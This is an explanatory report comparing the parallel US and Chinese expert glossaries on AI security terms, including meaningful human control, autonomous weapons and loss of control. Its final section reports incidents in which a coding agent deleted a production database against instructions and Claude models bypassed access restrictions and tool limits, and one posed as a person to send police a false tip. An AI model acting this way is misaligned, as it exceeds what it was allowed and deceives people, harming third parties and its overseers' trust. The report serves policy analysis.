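# Why US and Chinese Experts Define AI Security Terms Differently, and What Comparing the Definitions Achieves

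## The expert dialogue and its two glossaries

Since October 2019, American and Chinese experts have met regularly, outside official channels, to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. The hosts are the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each team has published a glossary of terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "loss of control". The glossaries define largely the same terms, but often differently, and some of the differences change which weapons or events a term covers.

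Both teams support human control over weapons, but they define it differently. Fu and Allen (2020) reported in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that both sides wanted AI-enabled weapons to operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". (Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, chaired CISS at the time, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, was president of Brookings.) The American glossary, published by Brookings (2024), defines "meaningful human control" mainly by what operators know. They must decide consciously, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have trained on. The Chinese entry, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), defines control by when people step in, and requires a human to confirm at critical points such as the moment before a strike.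 An operator who launches a weapon with a good understanding of what it will do, and then leaves it to find its target, might meet the American definition but not the Chinese one, so two delegations could sign the same statement on human control while expecting different things of each other's weapons.

### Track two, official talks and misperception

Official talks, which diplomats also call track one, are between serving government representatives. Track-two dialogues are between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. In May 2024, US and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official dialogue on AI. The same month, a group of American and Chinese professionals held a much quieter track-two exchange in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The Thailand meeting was not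 one of the Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, so the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is not the only unofficial channel on the subject.

Nobody at a track-two meeting can commit a government to anything. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, sees this as an advantage. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he argued that experts can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability", and that officials rarely have time to work through such questions themselves. His host, Ryan Hass of Brookings, said he had heard a good deal of scepticism about track two, both in government and since leaving it. The sceptics are at least right that participants lack official authority. At a public webinar in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a journalist asked how the two countries'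 approaches to military AI compared. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs war games for the dialogue, replied that no one on the panel could speak for either military.

The organisers mainly wanted to reduce misperception, or mistaken beliefs about what the other side means, can do or intends. Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the dialogue while at Brookings, described at the webinar how such beliefs can feed an arms race. One country sees its rival investing heavily in a new military technology and invests too, the rival responds in kind, and the build-up can end in a war that neither wanted. This worry was strong around 2018, after the AlphaGo program had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Trust between Washington and Beijing was low, and the two governments hardly discussed AI.

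Meserole also described a danger peculiar to AI. If each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail, and so isn't bothering with safeguards, each has a reason to cut corners on safety and rush its own systems out. The two sides can correct this mistaken belief about each other's competence by showing each other what they know.

### How the dialogue began and who takes part

In July 2019, Tsinghua's World Peace Forum included a session on AI technology and governance. Afterwards, as CISS's deputy director Xiao Qian recalled at the webinar, Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two countries could have a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to CISS, and the second in Munich the next February. Later meetings moved online because of the pandemic.

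Terminology was not on the original agenda. Fu and Allen list four topics for the first three rounds:

- targets that AI-enabled weapons should not attack;
- proportionality and human oversight;
- limits on the data used for training;
- the part the two countries should play in making international norms.

Colin Kahl, who now heads the American delegation, said at the webinar that participants found early on that they could not understand each other's positions precisely because they had no shared definitions.

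When travel resumed, the teams met in third countries, including Germany, Indonesia, Italy and the United Arab Emirates. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, put the total at 14 rounds by June 2026. Attendance grew from a little over 20 people at the fifth round in 2021 to more than 40 at the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026).

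Private donors fund the dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a statement from April 2024, names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, as funders. For the Bali round that June, CISS (2024) credited only Minderoo. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, also gave the opening remarks at the 2025 webinar and was one of three people who summed up the Munich round a month later.

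The Chinese side has published more about its membership than the American side. CISS named the 14 people in its glossary working group. Most are academics, in fields such as international relations and military law. Two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, and two more are retired senior colonels who used to work at the military's National Defense University. One of the serving professors, Zhu Qichao, was the Chinese project lead in 2021. Engineers have also taken part, including two from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state company, listed in Huang (2020), *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich*. However, an interim report from CISS, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), ends its list of the Chinese team with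 a few members who "prefer not to be identified".

The American glossary thanks its experts as a group without naming them. Some are known from the dialogue's events. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. CISS's account of the twelfth round (2025) mentions Tucker Hamilton, formerly the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. "Unofficial" means somewhat different things on the two sides, because the best-known Americans with defence experience have left office, while some of the Chinese members still hold posts at a military university. That probably brings the Chinese team closer to current military thinking, but it doesn't make their definitions government positions.

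The teams also had to find a way to keep working despite bad relations between their governments. Xiao said that each new batch of sanctions made the talks harder. They began in private and kept their findings confidential until December 2020. Meserole gave some credit to the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings, because people already knew one another when the pandemic forced them onto video. He also credited the memos that the two sides exchanged before the first rounds, in which each explained its understanding of certain topics. He thought the most important memos were those on how AI systems fail, which directly addressed the belief that the other side didn't understand the technology.

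War games came later and began as short hypothetical cases. Schneider wrote hers so that readers could not tell whether the country making the mistake was China or the United States. When the teams met in person, they sometimes played in mixed groups, working through how an error by an AI-enabled system might escalate a conventional war. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed what it feared most.

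### How the teams made the glossaries

The experts were already comparing how each side uses key military terms at home at the fifth round, in October 2021. At the seventh round they set up a terminology working group. According to CISS's interim report, the Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42. The group met by video in September 2023 to discuss 25 overlapping entries, and at that stage it planned to produce a single text. CISS (2023) reported that the experts agreed to settle the basic principles of a "joint glossary" and then release it.

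At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the US and Chinese teams took up their first six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. They released a comparison of the definitions that each government's own agencies had published. According to Brookings' April statement, they did not seek shared definitions because that would have meant settling for the lowest common denominator.

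The first two lists appeared in August 2024. Apart from small differences of wording, they have the same 26 headings in the same order, from weapons, unmanned platforms and machine learning to the chain of decision in an attack. The teams agreed on the headings but wrote the entries separately, using different sources. The American experts quoted the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms and its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, along with bodies such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Chinese experts used the People's Liberation Army's own dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia, national technical standards and a paper that China submitted to United Nations weapons talks in 2022. Where there was no official definition to use, both teams turned to scholars or wrote their own. For example, the American entry on meaningful human control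 comes from a primer by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre.

The second batch of terms dealt with risk. Xiao and Hamilton chaired a session on terminology at the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms at the session, and each side then defined nine of them. Brookings added its nine definitions on 15 March, and CISS posted its own a week later. The nine American terms include catastrophic and existential risk, AI controllability, strategic stability, and intentional and unintentional escalation.

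"Loss of control" took longer and was released separately. The teams worked on the concept in Dubai in November 2025, and both published an entry on 20 January 2026. The American entry is one sentence, while the Chinese one, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is a seven-page bilingual paper by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. It contains an overview, a definition, a list of countermeasures and a discussion of international law. Three weeks later, at the fourteenth round, the experts were again clarifying terms related to loss of control.

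### Parallel, unofficial and provisional

Neither glossary has official standing. The American experts write that they drew on government publications where they could but offer none of the definitions as authoritative, and that "official policy will supersede these interim definitions". If the Pentagon rewrites its directive on autonomous weapons, the entry that quotes it will be out of date. The Chinese team called its first list "interim findings" and issued it in the name of the CISS working group. Negotiators from either country would be wrong to quote the other country's glossary as official policy.

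The two glossaries are also separate lists, and neither team presents any definition as agreed. The introduction to the American text describes them as "parallel glossaries", one by each team. A few pairs of entries come close to agreement, and the two definitions of an unmanned system are almost identical in wording. Still, people close to the project have talked as if there were one agreed dictionary. Forrest told the webinar audience about "a common glossary". Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a report for the state newspaper China Daily, credited Kahl with announcing a "shared glossary" and described it as a common framework for experts from both countries. According to the transcript, Kahl said the teams had worked together to build "a glossary of AI terminology", which is looser than Brookings' own description but doesn't claim agreement.

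The joint glossary proposed in the 2023 plan may still be only a goal. Xiao said at the webinar that the two countries could produce one. As a precedent, she cited the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, published in 2022 after what she described as ten years of difficult discussions.

Her colleague Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through the terminology group in 2023, described a different aim. The exercise was "not just about agreeing on definitions", Dong said; "It's about understanding why we define things differently." This quotation follows Xu, because the machine-made Brookings transcript garbles "definitions" as "destinations". Dong said that comparing the two sides' concepts let the experts see where their perceptions of risk diverge, and she suggested some reasons, including technological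 tradition and security culture. But each published glossary gives its own team's definitions without comment on the other's, so readers have to compare the entries themselves to see where they differ.

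## How each side defines autonomous weapons and human control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons do, put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as governments were starting to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The phrase spread quickly, probably because almost anyone could agree with it while meaning something different. Horowitz and Scharre tried to define it in a March 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The US glossary quotes that primer.

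### Two definitions of meaningful human control

The Brookings entry has three components: "informed, conscious decisions" by operators; enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to keep the attack lawful; and design, testing and training that ensure "effective control". An army can do nearly all of this before anyone fires. A commander could gather the information hours before an attack, and the testing and training might have finished years earlier. None of the components specifies a point at which a person has to approve the target or mentions a way to call the weapon back, though "effective control" arguably implies a way to call it back.

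The CISS entry starts with the disclaimer that the phrase "is not an official military term"; scholars developed it in their papers. The working group wants human confirmation at "critical mission points", which include target verification, targeting, and the moment before a strike. The definition excludes relying "exclusively" on the predictions or judgment of sensors or of the weapon itself.

Some of the Chinese wording is loose. The list of critical points begins with "such as", so it isn't clear whether a human has to confirm at all of them or only at some. The word "exclusively" could also allow an army to rely mostly on the machine. The entry doesn't cover testing, training, the law, or what the human should know before confirming.

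An operator might approve targets as they appear on a screen, spending a few seconds on each, with no training in how the recognition software fails. This arguably satisfies the Chinese entry because a human has confirmed every strike, although a critic could reply that approval this hasty amounts to relying on the machine alone. It clearly fails the American entry because the operator's decisions aren't informed. A well-informed operator who launches a weapon and then leaves it alone would satisfy the American entry but not the Chinese one, so neither definition is simply stricter than the other.

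### The American definition and Directive 3000.09

The US government uses a different standard for its own weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US glossary quotes this standard in its entry on trustworthy AI but doesn't explain how the standard relates to meaningful human control.

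The directive doesn't define "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, pointed out in 2023 that the revised version was as unclear on this as the 2012 original. The open wording has some advantages for the Pentagon, because the right level depends on the weapon and where it is used. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to react, and a sensible level of human judgment there would be far too low for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. But another government can't tell from the phrase alone what an American weapon may do.

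The more specific requirements around the phrase are more helpful. A weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Its interface must show operators the weapon's state and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Any AI in the weapon must also be "governable", which means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that starts to behave in unintended ways.

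The US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the glossary copies from the directive, is broad. It covers any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the test is whether the weapon would attack if the operator did nothing.

The directive allows weapons that meet this definition, but in most cases senior officials must review them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different trio must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The main autonomous weapons exempt from this review are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment as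 targets, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are also exempt. The directive doesn't cover mines, even though a mine goes off without anyone confirming the target.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that these definitions had entered mainstream debates, including the Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the use of the company's AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

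CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explained that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or, contrary to a common belief, require a "human in the loop", and that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. The phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, whereas a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. The policy section of the 2023 text does not require a human in the loop either.

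The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch. But a Chinese analyst who took the statement literally would expect a person to confirm each strike by an American weapon, as the Chinese definition requires, even though the directive doesn't require it.

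#### The directive's status in late 2026

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year thereafter, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but as of early December the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

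The order worried some Democrats in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, asking how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. One of the safeguards he listed from the current directive was that weapons "allow for termination". Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he also thought Congress could help by writing the human role into law.

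Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that emphasised human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The bill borrows the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS observed, doesn't explain what that judgment would look like, so the central term would remain undefined even if the bill became law.

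### China's unacceptable and acceptable weapons

The Chinese glossary's entry for "autonomous weapons (systems)" reproduces three paragraphs from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) instead of defining the term. According to these paragraphs, autonomy is meant to make weapons less dependent on people and better able to survive and adapt in battle. They exclude systems that don't use their autonomy to kill, such as reconnaissance drones. They also warn that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and propose prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones.

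The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, confirmed in March that international forums use no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, so negotiators have no neutral alternative to the US and Chinese definitions.

China's paper gives five basic characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- **Lethality:** it carries a payload, and has the means, sufficient to kill.
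- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes in or controls the task at any stage.
- **No means of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

In the paper, China suggests that countries work towards a legal instrument banning autonomous weapons "with all of the five characteristics", modelled on the protocol that prohibits blinding laser weapons. As worded, the ban would not cover a weapon with only four of the five. The paper is less clear where it introduces the list with the words "should include but not limited to the following", which might suggest that the characteristics are only examples. This phrase also leaves it uncertain whether China might later add more conditions,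 which would narrow the ban, or more kinds of weapon, which would widen it.

Readers of the Chinese glossary could miss this. The CISS entry on weapons systems reproduces the five characteristics and states that unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" them. It leaves out the sentence about "all of the five", and the idea of banning such weapons appears only in a separate entry.

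A ban that covers only weapons meeting all five conditions would be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could let the software learn during development and freeze it before delivery, and the weapon would no longer count as evolving. The condition on indiscriminate killing narrows the ban further. International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish between fighters and civilians, so using a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful. China acknowledged that some of the terms were unfinished and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

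The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a study whose researchers concluded that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. The Chinese delegates they interviewed did not think the definition was narrow. They thought technology was moving so fast that weapons with no human oversight at all could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the ban deals with imaginary weapons, but it doesn't answer the complaint about weapons with only three or four of the characteristics, which are much closer to what armies can build and would want.

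The acceptable class covers weapons that may have a high degree of autonomy "but are always under human control". China said this means that people can use the weapons securely and reliably and can suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with humanitarian law. Countries would choose how to regulate these weapons and train the people who develop and use them.

The Chinese government's paper and the Chinese experts' glossary test for human control differently. The paper's main practical test is whether people can stop the weapon, while the test in the glossary's entry on meaningful human control is whether a human has confirmed the attack. A weapon that has a reliable off switch but needs no confirmation could pass the government's test and fail the experts'.

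### Two versions of a loitering munition

An example helps show what each definition covers. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army launches one to search a set area for armoured vehicles for no more than an hour. The army has tested the weapon and trained its crew. The software picks the vehicle and attacks without human approval, but an operator can watch through the camera and abort the attack by radio.

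Under the US definition, this is an autonomous weapon because it would attack if the operator did nothing. It needs senior review because it hunts targets rather than defending a base, a ship or another vehicle. It would probably meet the standard of appropriate human judgment if it did well in testing. Its limits on area and time are the kind the directive requires, and the abort link lets the operator shut it down.

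The weapon could also be under meaningful human control as the American glossary defines it, depending on what the operator knew at launch. If farmers were driving tractors in the area and the software sometimes mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, an operator who didn't know this would lack the information needed to keep the attack lawful.

The Chinese entry on meaningful human control is harder to satisfy. Nobody confirms the target before the strike, and being able to stop the strike isn't the same as confirming the target. The army could argue that an operator who watches the dive and lets it continue has in effect confirmed the target. That stretches the meaning of "confirmed", and the argument fails completely if the operator is watching several munitions at once and misses one. The weapon would probably not meet the definition unless the army added a step in which the operator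 approves each target.

Yet this munition is well outside China's proposed ban. It is lethal, but an operator can terminate the attack, it searches only for armoured vehicles, and it doesn't learn. It would probably count as acceptable because people can suspend it at any time.

Now suppose the enemy starts jamming radio signals, and the army buys a version with no radio link after launch, so nobody can abort the attack. Everything else stays the same, and the software still doesn't learn.

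This version is still an autonomous weapon under the US definition, but the directive is less clear about whether it would be allowed. The definition includes supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the lack of an override doesn't alone rule a weapon out. The rule on attacks that go wrong also lets the weapon break off by itself, for example by crashing into empty ground when the hour is up. But the Department of Defense also requires procedures for operators to deactivate the weapon's functions, and a way to disengage or deactivate AI systems that misbehave after deployment. An army with no link to the weapon probably couldn't meet these requirements unless it showed that an automatic shutdown was good enough. Approval looks doubtful and would depend largely on how the senior reviewers read these provisions.

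The munition could still be under meaningful human control in the American sense, because none of the three components expressly requires an abort link. The operator would need very good information at launch, though, because nobody could respond to later changes. A five-minute search over open desert would be easier to defend than an hour-long search near a road that civilians use. The munition clearly fails under the Chinese entry, because no human can confirm a target that the weapon chooses after contact has ended.

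China's ban still doesn't cover it. The munition is lethal, nobody can terminate it, and it probably counts as fully autonomous, although someone could object that a person set the area and the type of target. But it doesn't attack regardless of its target, and it doesn't evolve. It can't count as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. It therefore falls between China's two classes, and the working paper has no rule for such weapons.

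| Definition or standard | With an abort link | Without an abort link |
|---|---|---|
| US: autonomous weapon system | Yes | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09: appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably met | Doubtful |
| US glossary: meaningful human control | Met if the operator knows enough at launch | Possibly met, but harder |
| Chinese glossary: meaningful human control | Probably not met | Not met |
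| China's unacceptable class | No: one of the five characteristics | No: two or three of the five |
| China's acceptable class | Probably yes | No |

The Chinese experts' entry asks for more human confirmation at the moment of attack than either American standard does. But China's proposed ban covers neither munition and is far narrower than the US definition of an autonomous weapon. These positions are compatible because the entry describes what a group of scholars think good control involves, while the government's working paper proposes what should be illegal. An American reader would be badly wrong to conclude from the entry that China wants to ban weapons that can attack without human confirmation.

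A Chinese reader could make a similar mistake about the United States, because the American definition covers both munitions but is used only to decide which weapons need review. Neither government's text clearly forbids the munition without an abort link, which is probably the more dangerous of the two. The US requirement that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system comes closest to forbidding it, but that requirement is a Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite.

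In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University, who was in the Chinese glossary group, described the directive as restraint that the United States had institutionalised. He accurately summarised its standard of human judgment and its senior review. He thought China's efforts had taken a similar but "somewhat more explicitly regulatory form". That description is fair, since China has proposed a treaty and the directive is an internal policy, but readers can learn little from it about how many weapons either approach would restrict.

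### Intelligent weapons and the chain of decision

Two other pairs of entries complicate the comparison. The Brookings entry on "intelligent weapons" defines intelligence in unmanned systems, but not a weapon. It uses a technical framework that rates a system by how difficult its missions and environment are and how independent it is from people. Both munitions would get a score under this framework, and the version without a link would presumably score higher for independence, but the score would not help a commander decide whether to use it.

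The CISS entry describes actual equipment, defining intelligent weapons as weapons and other military equipment with technologies such as AI and sensors that give them "a certain level of" autonomous decision-making, target recognition, tracking and attack. It also includes a rule that humans "should retain the necessary capability to intervene" when such weapons reach relatively high levels of autonomy. Of the two munitions, only the one with an abort link follows this rule, so here too the Chinese experts are stricter than the ban their government has proposed.

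The Chinese category may also include things that the American definition of an autonomous weapon excludes. For example, headquarters software that finds targets and recommends them to an officer could count as intelligent military equipment, but it isn't an autonomous weapon in the American sense if a person then selects the target. Some American analysts want to broaden the American definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June order to update the directive, argued that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

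The entries on the "chain of decision" cover the steps in an attack but differ over who carries them out. Brookings defines four steps from US military targeting doctrine: developing, acquiring, positively identifying and validating a target. These are ordinary tasks for military staff, and the definitions don't mention AI. The two teams' shared heading also lists authorisation, termination and reset, but Brookings doesn't define them.

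In the Chinese entry, an AI system identifies the target, determines whether it is friend or foe, and then confirms it, which includes confirming that it is "a legitimate object of attack" under the laws of war. People give the system authority to make decisions and act within a defined scope, under their supervision and control. The definition of task termination gives several reasons a task might end, such as success, a lack of resources or the task becoming pointless, but its examples don't include a person deciding to call off the attack.

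This doesn't fit easily with the same glossary's entry on meaningful human control, where humans confirm at target verification. The two could be reconciled if the AI system checks the target first and a person then checks the result, which would respect the rule against relying "exclusively" on the machine. The person might be involved at the step called "decision confirmation". CISS describes this step as a set of "processes and mechanisms" for reviewing the AI system's decision, including its legality and risks, but doesn't specify that a human has to do the reviewing. If software can do it, the Chinese chain of decision would allow an attack that the entry on meaningful human control rules out.

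## How each side defines loss of control and catastrophic risk

Both teams' definitions of "loss of control" cover an AI system that nobody can direct or oversee. The Chinese definition also covers systems that people can still switch off, and the rest of its entry extends the term to cases where terrorists learn about weapons from a model that is working normally.

### The two definitions of loss of control

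The American glossary defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Brookings lists possible causes, such as misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. The list begins with "including", so a plain technical fault could count too. None of these causes is enough alone, so a model that lies to its users, for example, isn't out of control as long as people can still direct and oversee it.

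In ordinary English, being "unable to direct or oversee" something means being unable to do either. On that reading, people haven't lost control of a model that ignores instructions while engineers watch it and are ready to shut it down. A reader who thought one failure was enough would conclude that they have, and the rest of the entry doesn't make clear which reading is intended.

Li Qiang, who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established Chinese-language definition of loss of control for AI, so he started with the concept of control. Drawing on a 2024 work on command-and-control technology, he described control as requiring the ability to evaluate something clearly and accurately and adjust the process accordingly. He counted anything short of this as loss of control. Under his definition, published by CISS, people lose control when either a system "fails to operate in accordance with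 human-intended objectives" or they can't exercise "effective oversight and intervention".

So the American entry treats misalignment only as a possible cause of losing control, while the Chinese entry counts it as a loss of control in itself. Taken literally, the Chinese wording about objectives would even cover a translation program that gets a sentence wrong, since nobody intended the mistake. Li probably had something more serious in mind, because below the definition he quotes a 2025 white paper on "behavioral loss of control", in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) leaves its set course with "unpredictable physical consequences". But his definition doesn't require physical consequences.

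### Weapons knowledge and China's safety framework

The idea that terrorists' access to weapons knowledge is a loss of control comes from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the Chinese government drafted the framework with research organisations and companies and released it on 15 September 2025. Its publishers were a technical standards body and a computer emergency response body, both under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator.

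Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, stressed that the framework isn't binding. It could still become binding standards quickly, because the standards body drafted a plan to implement it only four months after the first version. Sheehan and Singer judged that its main audience was Chinese officials and developers. That makes it better evidence of Chinese specialists' concerns than a text written for foreign diplomats would be. However, they expected control of political content to remain the party's priority.

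Li quotes the framework on two very different dangers. One is a future AI system that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. An American expert would recognise this as loss of control, apart from the self-awareness.

The other passage concerns a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers train models on very broad collections of text that include basic theory about such weapons. Extremists could get this knowledge from a model, aided by software that lets it look up documents while it answers, and use it to design or make a weapon. In this passage, the governments that try to stop such knowledge from spreading lose control of the knowledge, rather than of the AI system.

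Sheehan and Singer call this danger misuse and treat loss of human control as a separate topic. Li has used the same distinction. He wrote a chapter for a Tsinghua report, Lu, Xiao and colleagues' *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), whose title describes the danger as "misuse" (滥用) of AI by non-state actors. According to its introduction, such misuse was an important topic when CISS and Brookings met in Munich in February 2026. Li may have put the weapons passage in his glossary entry mainly because the framework's heading contains the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), rather than because he thinks the two dangers are the same.

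Still, the entry's wording could mislead people planning joint work. Li's countermeasures, also from the framework, include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, tighter controls on who uses AI for what, and emergency response. A filter that refuses questions about nerve agents might stop a terrorist, but it would do little to stop an AI agent from copying itself to other computers. The framework proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for that danger. An American delegation that agreed to cooperate on loss of control might bring plans for shutting systems down and find the Chinese side ready to discuss export controls.

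The word also appears in official statements. In March 2026, China's defence ministry criticised American military AI and called in its headline for preventing *shikong*. The English headline beside it in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* uses "Technological Runaway" instead, so someone reading only the English would miss the connection with the glossary.

### Overall control and effective control

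Li ends his entry with two tests from international law that courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions.

A state has **overall control** of a group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training, equipping or supporting it. **Effective control** concerns particular acts, and Li's version requires proof that the state directly ordered them. The International Court of Justice applied the effective control test in 1986, when it found that American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua was not enough to make the United States responsible for their abuses. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred the overall control test in its 1999 Tadić appeal judgment.

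Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy, with "the AI system" replacing the armed group. A company that trains a model, pays to run it and plans its work would then have overall control almost by definition, even when the model did something nobody wanted. The effective control test would be too narrow, because agents choose most of their own steps without direct orders. Even an agent that did its job perfectly would spend most of its time outside effective control. Neither test depends on whether anyone could stop the system, although the ability to intervene is central to Li's own definition.

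The tests also serve a different purpose, which is to assign responsibility. If a government could escape responsibility by showing that it lacked effective control, it could most easily disown the worst failures. An AI system in an army is equipment, unlike an armed group, whose members make their own choices and can stand trial. A state is already responsible for what its armed forces do with their equipment.

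The analogy correctly shows that people can control a system's general course without controlling each act. But it also introduces "effective control", another phrase with two meanings. The American entry on meaningful human control uses it for what good design, testing and training achieve, while a lawyer applying Li's test would look for a direct order.

### Three events under the two definitions

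*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a real case in which a coding system deleted an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Regaining control was simple. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the system plainly departed from what people intended. It probably isn't one under the American definition, because people could still oversee the system and stop it. An American could argue that it qualifies because the user was unable to direct the system when it deleted the database, but that reading would make almost any disobedience a loss of control.

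A terrorist might persuade a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer could still monitor the model, retrain it or shut it down, so the American definition of loss of control doesn't apply. The failure might contribute to a catastrophe, which the American glossary defines separately. The Chinese weapons passage covers the event directly. Li's core definition is less clear, because the model has departed from the developer's objectives but is doing what the terrorist wants, and "human-intended" doesn't specify which human.

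The third event is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
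- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and the company briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the model had posed as a person who might know something about the case. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal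 evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Under the American definition this probably wasn't a loss of control, because Anthropic could stop its models at any time and cut off their web access. The best counterargument is that if a company takes two months to notice what its model has done, its oversight has failed in practice. But the American definition requires that humans be *unable* to oversee the system, and Anthropic seems to have been able to check and failed to do so in time.

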